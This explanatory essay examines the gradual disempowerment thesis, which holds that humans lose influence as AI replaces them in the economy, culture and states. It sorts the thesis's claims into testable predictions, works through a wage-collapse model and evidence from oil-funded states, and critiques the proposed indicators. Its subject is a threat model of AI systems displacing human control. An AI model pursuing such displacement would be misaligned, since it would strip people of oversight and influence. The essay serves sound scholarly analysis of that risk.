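# Predictions and falsifiers in the gradual disempowerment literature

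## What the thesis claims and what makes a prediction scorable

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states that results when artificial intelligence replaces people step by step. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper of January 2025. In their account, companies, governments and individuals find machines cheaper or better than people at one task after another, and those that keep relying on people lose to competitors that switch. Earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt mostly with people deliberately misusing the systems, or a system with bad goals making an abrupt bid for control. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how catastrophe could happen without misuse, a plotting AI system or a sudden jump in capabilities.

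A shorter version, retitled "Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment", appeared that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) keeps the argument and describes the eventual loss as "effectively irreversible", a phrase that matters a good deal for anyone who wants to test the argument.

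### The six claims

The argument runs through six claims, in this order:

1. Large societal systems, such as governments and markets, shape humanity's future, and at present they are fairly well aligned with people: broadly, they produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, and this dependence aligns them implicitly.
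3. If the systems come to depend less on human labour and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken, and outcomes might drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse. Money buys policy, and policy makes money.
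6. If the systems become more and more misaligned, especially all at once, people would likely end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. In the extreme they could not keep themselves alive. The authors count this as an existential catastrophe.

The second and least familiar claim concerns implicit alignment. Voting aligns a state with its citizens explicitly, but a state that needs them as taxpayers and soldiers has further reasons to serve them, and these make up its implicit alignment. Its revenue depends on their wages, so ministers have a reason to keep them healthy, schooled and in work, and its army consists of citizens who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator who faces no election has these reasons to some degree. If the revenue came from the profits of AI companies and machines did the soldiering, citizens could still vote, but a government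 that ignored their votes would lose neither money nor troops. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to have little incentive to represent its citizens. They add that people find implicit alignment hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, history offers no clean test case.

The first two claims concern the present and the past, so a historian can dispute them today. The sixth is the forecast, and a reader could accept the other five and still reject it, for instance because they expect voters to notice what is happening and stop it. The authors answer that companies with a growing share of the money would use it to sway both policy and public opinion, so the means of resistance would weaken too. This may be right, but it is also a prediction.

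### Relative and absolute disempowerment

"Disempowerment" can mean two outcomes, which produce different evidence. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between losing share and losing income. Suppose ordinary people receive 60 units of income in an economy of 100. The economy then grows tenfold while their share falls from 60% to 12%. They now receive 120 units, twice their original income, even though their share is a fifth of what it was. If their share falls to 1% instead, they receive 10 units, a sixth of their original income, and many of them are in serious trouble.

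Rising living standards are therefore evidence against absolute disempowerment but almost no evidence about relative disempowerment. Relative disempowerment has to be measured by shares, such as wages as a fraction of national income or how often policy follows public opinion. The sixth claim covers both outcomes and connects them through resources. Human flourishing takes a lot of resources, so a population with too little influence might eventually fail to keep what it needs. Someone could believe in relative disempowerment and still doubt that it would lead to absolute disempowerment.

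### What a scorable prediction needs

A prediction that a stranger could later mark right or wrong needs five things:

- an indicator, meaning a measurable quantity;
- a threshold, the value of the indicator at which the claim counts as borne out or refuted;
- a date, or a condition that starts the clock;
- a source that settles the matter;
- a probability.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, assembled 287 such questions to test AI forecasters. AI agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 came from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. In one question, the forecaster gives the probability, as of 1 July 2026, that the first estimate of UK GDP growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics settles it with its release of 13 August. The question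 specifies first estimates because statistical offices revise their GDP figures, and a revision could change the answer. For recurring statistics like this one, Wang and colleagues compute the threshold by a fixed rule from figures already public, so that nobody can choose it to suit the outcome.

Older forecasts show what goes wrong when a part is missing. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that he could learn little from it. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to score. A 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" by 2000 can't be scored, because nobody defined "large" or "significant". Claims about human influence tend to look more like the farm forecast. A precise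 number doesn't help either if nobody measures the quantity it refers to. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000, and the people who checked it had to guess, because their two sources disagreed and one of them started at age 15.

The probability has to be a number. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports a poll by the forecasting firm Good Judgment in which workshop participants took "fair chance" to mean anything from 15% to 75%. The "likely" in the sixth claim is similarly vague. Muehlhauser points out that a track record can't be judged without numbers either, because a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if the stated confidence was 50% and badly if it was 90%. The number also needs a date. A constant risk of 1% a year, independent from year to year, comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century, so two people who quote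 "1%" and "63%" may hold the same view.

### "Could", "will if" and "will by"

The wording of a claim determines what would refute it. The claim that "states could come to live mainly off taxes on AI" is about what is possible, so only an argument that this is impossible would refute it. Ordinary tax receipts would not, no matter how many years they covered.

"If AI does most paid work, governments will stop answering to voters" is a conditional prediction, so it can't be scored until AI does most paid work. Until then, current elections can't refute it and current layoffs can't confirm it. It would be refuted if AI did most paid work and governments still answered to voters as before. The prediction also needs to specify how long after the condition is met the effect should appear, because otherwise a defender could always say that the effect is still coming. The third and sixth claims both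 have this conditional form.

The prediction "By 2040 more than half of US federal revenue will come from taxes on AI companies" is easy to score. It fails if the accounts for 2040 show a share of half or less.

A falsifier is an observation, stated in advance, that would count strongly against a claim. For the conditional prediction above, one might be that AI does 80% of the paid work in some democracy for ten years and its voters still remove governments as often as they do now. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the disputed claim. Suppose someone thinks disempowerment is 40% likely, but would drop to 10% on learning that well-behaved AI systems let people keep their influence, or rise to 60% on learning that they don't. Whether such systems let people keep their influence is a crux for this person, while a question that would move their estimate only to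 39% or 41% is not. Without looking for cruxes, people who disagree about AI risk can argue for years about matters that would change neither side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an organised attempt to find cruxes, with 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger over the next century.

### Scoring forecasts and weighing evidence

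The usual mark for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

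A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probabilistic forecast was accurate. When a prediction market gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare and the court upheld the law, a *New York Times* journalist declared the forecast wrong. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* points out that this was a mistake, because the market had also given a 25% chance that the law would survive. Humanity can lose its influence at most once, so a fair test of the gradual disempowerment thesis has to rest on many smaller questions.

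Average Brier scores also undervalue foresight about rare events. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is modestly better than chance on the coin tosses averages about 0.1. The second forecaster's score is lower, and therefore better, which is the wrong ranking if the goal is to predict catastrophes.

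A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is on one view than on its rival. If one camp gave a result a 50% chance and the other gave it 10%, the ratio is 5. A neutral observer who started at even odds should then move to 5 to 1 in favour of the first camp, or about 83%, if the result occurs, and drop to about 36% if it doesn't. If believers in gradual disempowerment gave a fall in junior office hiring a 60% chance and sceptics gave it 55%, the fall would be very weak evidence for their view, however alarming it seemed.

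The 50% and 10% come from an illustration in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). The illustration shows the kind of bet, placed before a jointly designed study, that could end a stalemate between people who think long-range forecasting is possible and people who think it is futile. Neither side had said beforehand how much any given result would change its view, and Tetlock and colleagues conclude that this left both positions unfalsifiable. Positions on gradual disempowerment will also be unfalsifiable if neither side states its ratios beforehand.

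### Why slow, permanent change is harder to score

Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of which did not come due until 2022. The subjects were slow-moving, but the questions were about specific events, such as whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, or whether its borders would change, with recognition by at least one other state. Ideally, each question would be clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer without asking what the words meant. Disputes still arose, such as whether India counted as a nuclear power before its 1998 tests, since it had exploded a device in 1974 but had not declared itself a weapons state.

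The results are mildly encouraging for long-range forecasting. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged a Brier score of 0.034 on their subject, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092). The groups were small, though, and the questions concerned changes that happened in 12% to 23% of cases over 25 years, whereas the disempowerment of humanity has no past cases from which to estimate a rate.

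Gradual disempowerment also would not happen on a single date. People would lose influence over time, and any threshold for counting it as lost is a judgment call. The indicator may disappear over decades because, as Muehlhauser warns, agencies may stop reliably measuring what they measure today. A population that had lost its influence might be poorly placed to insist on honest statistics, which would make the hypothesis harder to test.

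The claim that the loss of human influence would be permanent is even harder to score. A recovery after twenty years would refute it, but if influence were still low by then, the claim would remain unconfirmed because influence could recover later. We can only score a proxy, such as the claim that influence will stay below some level for a set number of years and that the known means of restoring it will be gone.

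Acting early can still make sense, because a modest chance of an irreversible loss can justify a small precaution long before anyone can settle the question. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that rigorous answers to the questions that matter most for policy may take decades, and by then it may be too late. It proposes a portfolio of questions and predicts that the most useful forecasters will be people who update quickly on short-range evidence and so guide small policy changes in time. This reasoning has a limit, because it would equally excuse any frightening story told without details. Proponents can't demonstrate the final outcome in advance, but they can say which early signs they expect, at what level and by when. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for research that includes estimating the degree of disempowerment.

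## Which statements in the 2025 paper are predictions

Kulveit and colleagues describe most of their scenario using "might" and "could". AI systems might outcompete people for land and energy, financial markets might move too quickly for human traders, and citizens might live under laws that AI systems wrote and no human can understand. These sentences describe possibilities, so years in which none of these things happen cannot refute them.

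Their conditional predictions commit them to more. If AI labour replaces human labour, for example, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers.

The boldest statements are in the executive summary and have no explicit condition: decision-makers at all levels "will soon face pressures" to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will eventually lose out to those who don't.

The paper states some claims more firmly in its executive summary than in its chapters. In the summary, states that live on AI profits "will have little incentive" to represent citizens, while in the chapter on states they "might become less responsive". In the summary, those who resist are displaced, while in the chapter on the economy, companies with strict human oversight are at a likely disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". A critic who scores the summary and a defender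 who quotes the chapters could therefore reach different verdicts. It seems fair to use the firmer wording, since Kulveit and colleagues repeated it in the lay summary of their conference version.

The authors think intervention is still possible, so most of their predictions are about what happens "by default", if nobody intervenes effectively. If people keep their influence, a defender can claim that whatever policies were in force made the difference. The only way to prevent this is to say beforehand which policies would count as an intervention. A worldwide cap on AI ownership of assets presumably would, unlike ordinary unemployment benefits.

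The table sorts ten of the paper's claims. The paper doesn't include observations that would refute them, so the last column is based on the wording of each claim. That column leaves out the thresholds and dates needed to score the claims.

| Claim | Kind | Condition | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers will soon face pressure to reduce human involvement | Flat | None | AI can do the work for years, and managers and officials still feel no such pressure |
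| Those who resist the pressure eventually lose their place | Flat | None stated, though the pressure must exist | Organisations that keep people in charge survive as often as their rivals, over a long period |
| Firms that keep strict human oversight lose competitiveness | Conditional, "would likely" | AI makes better and faster business decisions | Closely supervised firms match the profits and survival of rivals in the same industry |
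| Money stops flowing mainly to workers | Conditional, "by default" | AI labour replaces human labour | AI does most of the work, and wages still make up most of national income |
| Labour's share of GDP tends toward zero | Detail of a scenario | The economy moves to AI labour | AI can do nearly every task, and the share settles well above zero |
| Households lose spending power | Conditional | Labour's share falls without unprecedented redistribution | Labour's share falls, redistribution stays ordinary, and households keep their spending power |
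| AI-funded states have little incentive to represent citizens | Conditional | Taxes on AI profits become the main revenue | Such states go on changing policy when voters want them to |
| Misalignment in one system spreads to others | Conditional, "by default" | One system has drifted from what people want | The other systems stay put for decades, or pull the first one back |
| Limits on AI influence serve mostly as stopgaps | Flat, "will likely" | None stated, though someone must adopt limits | A limit holds for decades although evading it would pay |
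| People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes | Conditional, "would likely" | Societal systems become increasingly misaligned | The systems drift badly, and people regain control of them |

The first two rows have no deadline more specific than "soon" and "eventually". It is unclear whether the claim about labour's share is a forecast or only a detail of a scenario, because it appears in a subordinate clause ("while human labor share of GDP gradually tends toward zero") within a scenario that opens with "we might see". If it is a forecast, it is one of the most useful claims in the paper, because statistical offices already publish that share.

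The claim that misalignment spreads from one system to another needs more argument than the paper gives it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that systems can influence each other whether or not the influence serves human values. For example, the tobacco industry used its money for decades to sway both governments and culture. But influence can also run the other way, as when a government regulates an industry. For misalignment to spread on balance, a system that is becoming misaligned must influence the aligned systems more than they influence it. The paper's better argument is that using one system to fix a problem in another moves the problem. If the state supports people whom AI has put out of work, they depend on the state, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. This argument would be wrong if a country replaced most wages with public payments and its citizens kept their influence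 over the government.

### Figure 1: wages rise, then collapse

The paper's first figure shows wages growing for a while as AI takes over work, then collapsing before the last task is automated. The caption calls this a simplified model of a potential trajectory, so the figure illustrates a possibility. It was inspired by simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can perform all the tasks humans can.

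Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Either machines or people can do the tasks below a certain line in this ranking, and only people can do the tasks above it. The line moves up as technology improves.

The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one can't easily make up for less of another. When machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, where their work supports more output than before, and wages rise. But each further step of automation leaves fewer tasks that only people can do, and eventually there are more workers than those tasks can absorb. The surplus workers have to do work that machines could do, and employers will pay them no more than the equivalent machine costs. Competition then lowers everyone else's wage to the same level. This can happen while many tasks still require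 a human.

Investment has the opposite effect, because more machines produce more of the automated tasks and so make the human tasks scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

With one unit of labour and the values that Korinek and Suh chose, output *Y* and the wage *w* are

*Y* = *A* / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²)

*w* = *A*(1 − Φ)² / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²)²

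Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the capital stock and *A*, the general level of productivity, is 0.5. The formulas hold as long as *K* is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). Otherwise labour has lost its scarcity and the wage is simply *A*. The simulations start with Φ at about 61% and *K* at 4.6, which gives workers about 66% of total income. Putting other values into the formula shows how the race can go:

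| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays at 4.6 | Wage if capital has doubled to 9.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.05 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.52 |

If capital doubles while automation rises from 61% to 80%, the wage rises from 1.40 to 1.67. If automation then reaches 90% before capital grows further, the wage falls to 0.52, even though only people can do the remaining tenth of tasks.

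Korinek and Suh simulated four futures:

- In "business as usual", the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise forever.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before that point. Growth afterwards settles at 18% a year.
- If machines can do everything within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
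- If a burst of automation leaves behind a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse and then recover. The recovery starts around year nine, once enough capital has built up.

The figure in Kulveit and colleagues' paper matches the 20-year case, which depends heavily on the assumption that the human-only tasks run out. If some hard tasks always remain, the outcome depends on the speed of automation. In that version of the model, with the same parameter values, wages eventually collapse only if the human-only share shrinks by more than about 18% a year. Below about 9% a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which restates the four scenarios, warns that wages may fall if automation goes too quickly, even if it is never complete.

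### What today's wage data can tell us

This model produces rising wages both in business as usual and in the first years of the 20-year scenario. Their likelihood ratio, in the terms of the previous section, is therefore close to 1, so rising wages are little evidence against gradual disempowerment.

If rising wages can't refute the thesis at this stage, they can't support it either, so proponents shouldn't treat a good year for pay as a sign of coming collapse. Falling wages would be more informative, but they might be temporary, as in the scenario where pay recovers after about nine years. Average wages can also mislead. In an extension of the model with workers of different skills, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while automation devalues the labor of most workers.

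Output growth would help to tell the scenarios apart, since 2% a year is easy to distinguish from 18%. In the main simulations, a lasting wage collapse comes with the faster growth, so a fall in wages during ordinary growth would suggest another cause, or at least another model. One candidate is a model in which production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Korinek and Suh find that in this case wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity after 25, even at the business-as-usual pace of automation. The most direct indicator would be the share of tasks that still need a person, but these tasks are much smaller than the ones in official job databases, and no statistical office counts them.

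The same model is relevant to the claim that limits on AI will be stopgaps. Korinek and Suh consider a society that reserves some jobs for people, such as judges and priests, even though machines could do them. With enough reserved jobs, wages keep growing. They also find that slowing automation can benefit workers considerably, but at the cost of a growing fraction of output. Kulveit and colleagues expect this cost to weaken the limits, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the value it sacrifices. Reserved jobs may therefore work economically, but it is unclear whether voters and governments would keep paying for them.

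### Prosperity as a mask

Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to come with strong growth, and this apparent prosperity could hide the shift in economic power. They describe states and culture in a similar way. A state that runs on AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, and it might still hold elections. Human culture might flourish more than ever and yet become marginal. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences, but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

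Almost any standard of living is consistent with either relative or absolute disempowerment, so living standards alone cannot provide evidence against the thesis.

The masking claim seems plausible, since a rich minority shareholder can lose control of a company while the dividends rise. But the shareholder can check by looking up the votes. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives two figures that could provide a similar check for the economy. Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The second figure may be the better test, since the paper allows that people could live on capital income or public payments after wages have dwindled. If AI did most of the work and households still accounted for about 70% of spending, the claim that the economy had stopped serving human demand would be hard to defend.

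A defender could reply that AI systems now choose what households buy, so the spending is only nominally human. That may be true, but it would be a new claim and would need its own evidence, for example that people regret these purchases more than the ones they used to make unaided. Without that requirement, a defender could dismiss each failed indicator as hiding disempowerment.

### Harms nobody can recognise in advance

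In their conclusion, Kulveit and colleagues warn of types of harm that we can't easily conceptualise "or even recognize in advance". This is a sensible reason for caution but nearly worthless as a prediction, because something unforeseen always goes wrong, and a proponent could later claim almost any misfortune as the harm in question. The paper should therefore get no credit for harms that nobody named beforehand.

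The 2025 paper names some economic harms and suggests an order in which they might appear. Goods that use a lot of physical resources might first become more expensive, and some necessities might later become unavailable. Meanwhile, anything made mostly by cheap machine thinking, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could be abundant. The paper hedges these statements with "might" and "could", but they describe a specific pattern in which housing, food and energy would become harder to afford while the economy as a whole boomed. If AI took over most production and these goods became steadily easier to afford, that would count against the claim that scarce resources could lead to absolute disempowerment.

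### What remains testable

The claim of implicit alignment, described in the previous section, is that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. We can test this now, because institutions already differ in how much they need people, by checking whether the less dependent ones serve people worse. Another core claim is that AI will follow existing bad incentives more aggressively than people did. Researchers can test this one product at a time, for instance by comparing how AI companions and older social media affect users. Historians can already study how problems spread between the economy, culture and the state.

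The prediction about the final outcome can't be tested until its condition is met. The same is true of most of the claim that alignment weakens as reliance on people falls, but governments that have relied for decades on money their citizens didn't earn provide a partial test.

### Do states that live on oil answer less to their citizens?

Political scientists call a state that relies on outside income, such as oil revenue, a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as their main example of a government that needs its citizens less and grows more independent of them. In the AI case, profits from AI would take the place of oil revenue.

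*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) was the first careful statistical test of the idea, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each state from 0 to 10 for democracy and tested whether fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted the score five years later. The model controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the state's earlier score. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 lost about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people and bring the state less money, had no such effect.

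Ross also tested taxation, the mechanism that matters most for the AI argument. States that raised more of their revenue through taxes on incomes, profits, goods and services were more democratic a year later. Including this measure shrank the oil effect by 17%, so taxation may explain some of the effect, but probably not most of it. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when Ross used a lag of two or three years instead of one, which fits poorly with a theory about slow changes in how governments treat people.

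A more basic problem was that oil states may differ from other states in ways that have nothing to do with oil. One remedy is a fixed-effects model, which essentially compares each country with itself over time. When Ross tried this, the oil effect was no longer statistically significant, a result that appears in a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo based their 2011 challenge on this point. Using fixed effects on data from 1800 to 2006, they found no sign that oil or minerals held democracy back. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually. Resource wealth was associated with less democracy in only eight of them and with more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

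Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and came to a different conclusion. They first objected that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country analysis had no control group. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil moved further and faster. Their second objection concerned the dates. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

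This reply is convincing on the timing, but the effect is modest. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is placed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is placed in 1984. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in scores. Lall, who used a statistical method to fill in the missing data, also sided with Andersen and Ross against Haber and Menaldo.

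Oil seems to have affected politics once governments received the money. If AI companies keep most of their profits, as the oil companies once did, the rentier comparison doesn't apply, and the thesis has to rely on the companies' own influence over the state.

Other studies complicate the mechanism. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, studied autocracies in 114 countries between 1947 and 2007 and found that rising oil income protected rulers from rival autocratic groups but did not make a transition to democracy less likely. It also went with higher military spending, which may deter coups. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI might remove security forces' power to overthrow a government, and these findings fit that argument better than their argument about taxes. The effect of oil also varies by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad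 Dunning showing that Latin American dictatorships with oil were *more* likely to democratise than those without it. Still, Ross's literature review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

All this mostly concerns dictatorships, whereas the AI prediction is most alarming for today's democracies. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, examined the two cases separately in data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Greater dependence on resources made an autocracy less likely to become a democracy, in both the short and the long run, but had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived.

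Norway is the hard case for the thesis. In 1995 its fuel exports were 13.5% of GDP, a larger share than Iran's in 1983, yet Ross saw no discernible harm to its democracy. Wiens and colleagues attribute this to timing, because Norwegians already had institutions that let them monitor and punish their leaders when the oil money arrived. Today's established democracies would also have such institutions before any AI money arrived, so going by the closest historical comparison, we should expect these democracies to survive it.

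Defenders of the thesis have two good replies. First, Wiens and colleagues classify each country as either a democracy or an autocracy, so they would miss a state that kept its elections but gradually stopped listening to voters, which is what relative disempowerment would look like. Second, oil replaced only some of Norway's tax revenue. Norwegians still did the country's work, staffed its ministries and served in its army, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI taking over all of these roles. I find the second reply stronger, but if a democracy would break only when its government lost every kind of dependence on its citizens at once, then the oil states, which lost one kind, are weak evidence for the thesis as well as against it.

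## Indicators named, and the thresholds they lack

The oil states test the thesis indirectly, through one source of government money. A direct test would measure how much influence people have over the economy, culture and the state, and check whether it falls as AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues suggest what to measure in their chapter on reducing the risk. They also admit that for many of these systems we have no outside reference point for how well they serve people now, which makes it hard to set a baseline for measuring a decline.

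### What the paper proposes to measure

The table lists the paper's main indicators. Kulveit and colleagues mostly just name them, so the directions of change in the third column are inferences from their argument. The last column gives a benign explanation for the same change.

| Indicator | Do data exist? | Change that suggests disempowerment | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Yes, over a long period | Falls | Households own the capital that replaces their wages |
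| AI's share of GDP | No, national accounts have no such category | Rises | People own the AI and direct it |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | No regular count | Rise | Managers still set the goals |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | No regular count | Rises | The AI reorders printer paper |
| Wealth in AI-heavy versus human-centred industries | Partly, but nobody has agreed which industries are which | Shifts to AI-heavy ones | Ordinary savers own the shares |
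| AI-made share of widely consumed content | Partly, for some platforms | Rises | People use AI to make what they had in mind |
| Relationships between people and AI | Partly, from surveys and chat logs | More numerous and deeper | They add to human company |
| Complexity of legislation | Yes, anyone can compute it from published laws | Rises | The world became more complicated |
| AI's role in law, policymaking and security | Scattered | Grows | Officials get better advice and still decide |
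| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Partly | Falls | Politicians have ignored voters for other reasons |

None of these indicators has a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds or tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised are an open research question, so no value of any indicator would currently refute the thesis. Suppose labour's share of US GDP fell from around 60% to 50% in ten years. That would break a pattern more than a century old, and believers would surely cite it. But nobody has said beforehand whether 50% is low enough to count as evidence for the thesis, or whether a share of 58% in 2040 should count against it.

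Statisticians know how to calculate labour's share of GDP, but the paper also proposes measuring AI's share, as a category separate from both labour and capital, and it isn't obvious what that would mean. Suppose a firm's output is worth 1,000, of which 600 goes on wages, and the firm replaces half its staff with AI services that cost 100. AI's share is 10% if we count what the firm pays for the services, and 30% if we count the wages of the people they replaced. The gap widens as AI gets cheaper. By the first measure, very cheap AI could do nearly all the work in an economy while its share of GDP stayed close to zero.

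Nobody has defined "major" or "primarily" in the indicator for corporate decisions, just as nobody defined "large" in the old forecast about farms. If a manager approves 98 of every 100 recommendations from an AI system, it is unclear whether the manager or the system made the decisions. Somebody usually sets an AI agent's budget, and it's debatable whether that counts as supervision.

The cultural indicator is more precise than it may seem, because it concerns content that many people consume. AI could make most of the songs on a streaming service even if few people listened to them, so counting uploads would exaggerate its influence.

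Kulveit and colleagues propose the complexity of laws as a proxy for whether people can understand them. Complexity is easy to compute, for example from a law's length and number of cross-references, but tax codes confused most readers long before AI, and people with an AI assistant might understand a long statute better than they would understand a short one alone. For democratic mechanisms, one existing source is *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, which covers forecasts about threats to US democracy. One example is a question about whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election. Such a question would detect an attack on elections, whereas the thesis predicts that elections will carry on as usual but matter less.

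The paper also calls for tests of how well AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent ideologies. These would measure AI's potential to affect people's influence, so a high score would be a warning rather than evidence that people had already lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues also want early-warning signs of feedback loops between the economy, culture and the state, and studies of AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation. Such studies would help test the claim that misalignment spreads from one societal system to another.

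### Where a threshold could come from

More than a year after the paper, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) wrote in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research institute RAND, that there were still no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. They cite theories that people who lose too much decision-making power also lose the skills, institutions and political standing they would need to get it back. Their own model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups combine their members' preferences into decisions, and describes decision-making in terms of coalitions.

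A simple committee shows why coalitions might help define a threshold. Suppose a board of seven decides by majority vote, and three members always vote as an AI system advises. The other four can still defeat the AI's recommendation if they vote together. If one of them also starts to follow the advice, the remaining three can never defeat it. The share of members who follow the AI has risen only from 43% to 57%, but the others have lost all their power to overrule it. The voting rule sets the threshold at four members, so nobody has to guess it.

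Most institutions have messier rules, and real people don't always follow advice. Still, this seems a more promising way to find thresholds than picking a round number for the labour share. One could ask how many judges, legislators or shareholders would have to defer to AI before the rest could no longer reverse a decision.

### Douglas's portfolio

On 29 May 2025, Raymond Douglas, the paper's second author, published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of work he hoped other people would do. In an item on indicators, Douglas asks which features of the world are relevant, how to measure or approximate them, and how to forecast them. He also wants a representative set of indicators, with some allowance for things that are important but hard to measure.

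Douglas adds that the indicators should suit the people who will use them. Governments need figures they can understand and act on, but he notes that governments might have reasons to reduce human influence in the long term. A government with such reasons would be a poor choice to collect the evidence.

Acting on an indicator can also spoil it, because a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it (Goodhart's law). If a law required a human signature on every refused loan, the share of refusals with one would soon reach 100%, whether or not anyone read the files. Douglas thinks that red tape against disempowerment is "basically doomed in the long term" but crucial in the short term, so somebody has to work out which rules would be both useful and feasible.

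A portfolio of indicators is sensible because every indicator in the table has an innocent explanation, and these explanations are less likely to all be true at once. But a portfolio also gives a careless proponent more chances to find bad news. Suppose each of ten indicators has a 10% chance of moving in the alarming direction for reasons unrelated to AI. If they move independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but the chance that four or more do is only about 1.3%. Real indicators would be correlated, so several would give false alarms at once more often than this. Whoever builds the portfolio needs to say in advance how many indicators must move, and how far.

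Douglas didn't propose any indicators or thresholds in the post. He said this was the project he most wished he could do himself but was making no effort on, and that useful progress was possible even on small parts of it.

### Using AI is not the same as losing influence

Most indicators in the table measure how much AI does. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such adoption metrics don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, programmers might be building more of what they wanted than ever. Kulveit and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since they list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as another open question.

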